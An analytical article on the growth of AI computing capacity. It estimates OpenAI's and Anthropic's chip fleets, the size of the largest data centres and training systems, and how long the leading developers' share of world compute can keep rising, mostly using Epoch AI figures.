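There is no equally good estimate for the whole industry before ChatGPT. The closest, from Epoch AI, covers only Nvidia, whose total installed computing power has grown about 2.3× per year since 2019. H100-generation chips already made up 77% of that total, so the average includes at least part of the surge, and growth before 2023 was probably slower. So even at the lower rate since 2024, chip sales don't seem to have fallen below their earlier pace.

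### How fast did OpenAI's fleet grow?

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It gave the figures in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, which Epoch AI converted into H100-equivalents. The last column shows the largest training run the whole fleet could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit arithmetic.

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Largest possible 90-day run (FLOP) |
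|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |

OpenAI's power capacity grew 3.1×/year, and its computing capacity grew faster, at 4.1×/year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, with a short delay. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so it provides about 76% more computing power per watt.

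The growth rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. The 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which alone would put growth in computing capacity anywhere from 3.7 to 4.7×/year.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from the company's reported cloud spending and the price of renting chips. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, but 506,000 for the end of 2024 instead of about 386,000. The fleet would then have grown 3.2-fold during 2025 instead of 4.5-fold. The intervals of the two estimates overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the one from power because OpenAI disclosed the power figures directly. The fleet clearly grew several-fold in 2025, but it is less certain that it exactly quadrupled.

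The part of the fleet available for developing models probably grew more slowly than the whole. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development (R&D) in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and the rest for serving users. Its cloud spending rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while its estimated spending on R&D compute rose about 1.8-fold.

Even so, the fleet was big enough for larger runs than the known ones. GPT-6 Astra's reported 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about a sixth of the end-2025 fleet for 90 days. A run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the lowest trend projection for December 2026, would have taken about two-thirds. OpenAI could hardly have spared that much in early 2026, but doing so would have become easier as new data centres opened during the year.

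#### Was Anthropic growing even faster?

Anthropic's fleet seems to have grown faster than OpenAI's in 2025, but the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 5.7-fold, from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later.

Epoch AI based the first of these two estimates on reported cloud spending and the second mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison looked. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, so part of the 5.7-fold increase could come from the change of method.

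Some independent evidence supports the 2025 estimate. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere. A total above a million is plausible, so the 2024 figure may be the less reliable of the two.

### What do the 2026 figures add?

Most of the evidence for 2026 is about spending, which can grow faster or slower than compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Converting these figures into computing capacity also requires knowing how prices changed.

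Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys barely changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. But by May 2026, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, which Epoch AI thinks was mostly due to OpenAI and Anthropic competing for capacity.

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If each dollar bought a third more computing power than in 2025, OpenAI's compute would grow fourfold. If all of its computing power cost 30% more per unit, its compute would grow only 2.3-fold. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long-term contracts.

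Anthropic's accounts show how large the price effect can be. Its spending on chips, power and data centres rose 77% in one quarter, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended share-sale filing that about half of the later figure, $5.0 billion, went on short-term compute that cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute cost twice as much and Anthropic had bought none the quarter before, its compute would have grown about 32%, less than half as fast as its spending.

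Future commitments are an even worse guide to current capacity. Anthropic's total about $895 billion. Some of the contracts last 20 years, and others don't begin until 2028 to 2031 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Capacity figures avoid the price problem. 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), an AI-written news brief, reports that in the same amended filing Anthropic forecasts more than 3.5 GW by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. Its power capacity would then grow at least 2.5-fold in 2026, from 1.4 GW. If computing power per watt improves by a third each year, as it did in OpenAI's fleet, Anthropic's computing capacity would grow about 3.3-fold in 2026 and 2.7-fold in 2027.

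Outside forecasts were higher. In May, some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, which would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity. A chart that Parekh published in October still showed 5 GW for Anthropic. Anthropic's own forecast should carry more weight, although it is a minimum and the power figures may not all be measured the same way. OpenAI also expects slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it has 12 GW at the end of that year, its power will have grown 2.5×/year, down from about 3×/year since 2023.

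### The largest data centres and training systems

The number of chips at one site also limits the size of a run. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3× per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. By November, Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million, slightly above the trend line.

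This series starts almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether growth changed at that point. It also counts every chip at a site, even if several companies share them. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, SpaceXAI.

Growth at the largest site may be about to slow. Meta's Hyperion, the biggest known project, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2, an increase over 14 months equivalent to about 2.2× per year. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a new project is unlikely to reach that size before Hyperion. An existing site could still expand faster than planned, as Colossus 2 did in 2026 when it passed the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had projected.

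Nesov's estimate is useful because it starts in 2022 and covers the systems that companies use for training, rather than whole data centres. In a forum comment from 2025, Nesov put their growth at about 12-fold every two years, or 3.5×/year:

| Year | Chips | Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Total speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
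| 2026 | 400,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²¹ |

Total speed grew 14-fold in the first two years and 10-fold in the next two. The difference is too small to show a slowdown, because each figure is a round estimate of one system. The number of chips grew about fourfold in both periods, and the rest of the growth came from faster chips.

The 2026 row, a forecast for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, seems to have been about right. Epoch AI's table of sites projects 1.0 million H100-equivalents there by 1 November 2026, which matches 400,000 Blackwell chips. At 40% utilisation, such a system could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But it would only now be ready to start one, so the model might not appear until well into 2027.

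The compute of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5×/year from 2019 to early 2025, more slowly than Nesov's 3.5×/year. The 2.5× figure comes from a trend through many systems, while Nesov picked one system for each date, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that growth sped up after ChatGPT.

### How long can the leading companies outgrow the industry?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, which can't continue forever. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share changes according to a simple formula:

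share after t years = starting share × (companies' growth ÷ world growth)^t

If the companies start with 20% of the world total and grow 4×/year while the total grows 3×/year, their share rises by a third each year. It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. It would pass 100% a few months later, which is impossible, so the companies' growth must slow to roughly the world rate by then.

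The result of this illustration, which You calls naive, depends heavily on the growth rates. In the second row below, growth in the world's stock slows to the current growth rate of chip sales. The third row keeps that change and also slows the two companies' growth to the rate implied by Anthropic's filing for 2026.

| Companies' growth, ×/year | World growth, ×/year | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
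|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The companies' growth would also have to slow sooner if other leading developers grew as fast. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 38% of the 16 million in use. If the five developers' combined compute grew 4× a year while the total grew 3×, their share would reach 80% in about two and a half years. It isn't clear that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are growing that quickly, though.

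In practice, the leading companies may never reach 80%. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. To get more of the existing compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to offer its owners more than it is worth in its current uses. Anthropic has already done so once, when SpaceXAI agreed to rent it all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal raised Anthropic's share without requiring any new chips.

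Once their share stops rising, the companies can keep growing 4×/year only if the whole industry does. If the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.49×/year, spending would have to grow about 2.7×/year. From You's suggested starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, when it would equal about 7% of current world output. You thinks growth like that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

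Training runs could keep growing even if fleets grew more slowly. Constant spending on chips would still enlarge a company's fleet for years, and the company could give more of that fleet to a single run. But if its largest run uses a sixth of the fleet, that share can rise at most sixfold, enough for only about 16 months of growth at 4× per year.
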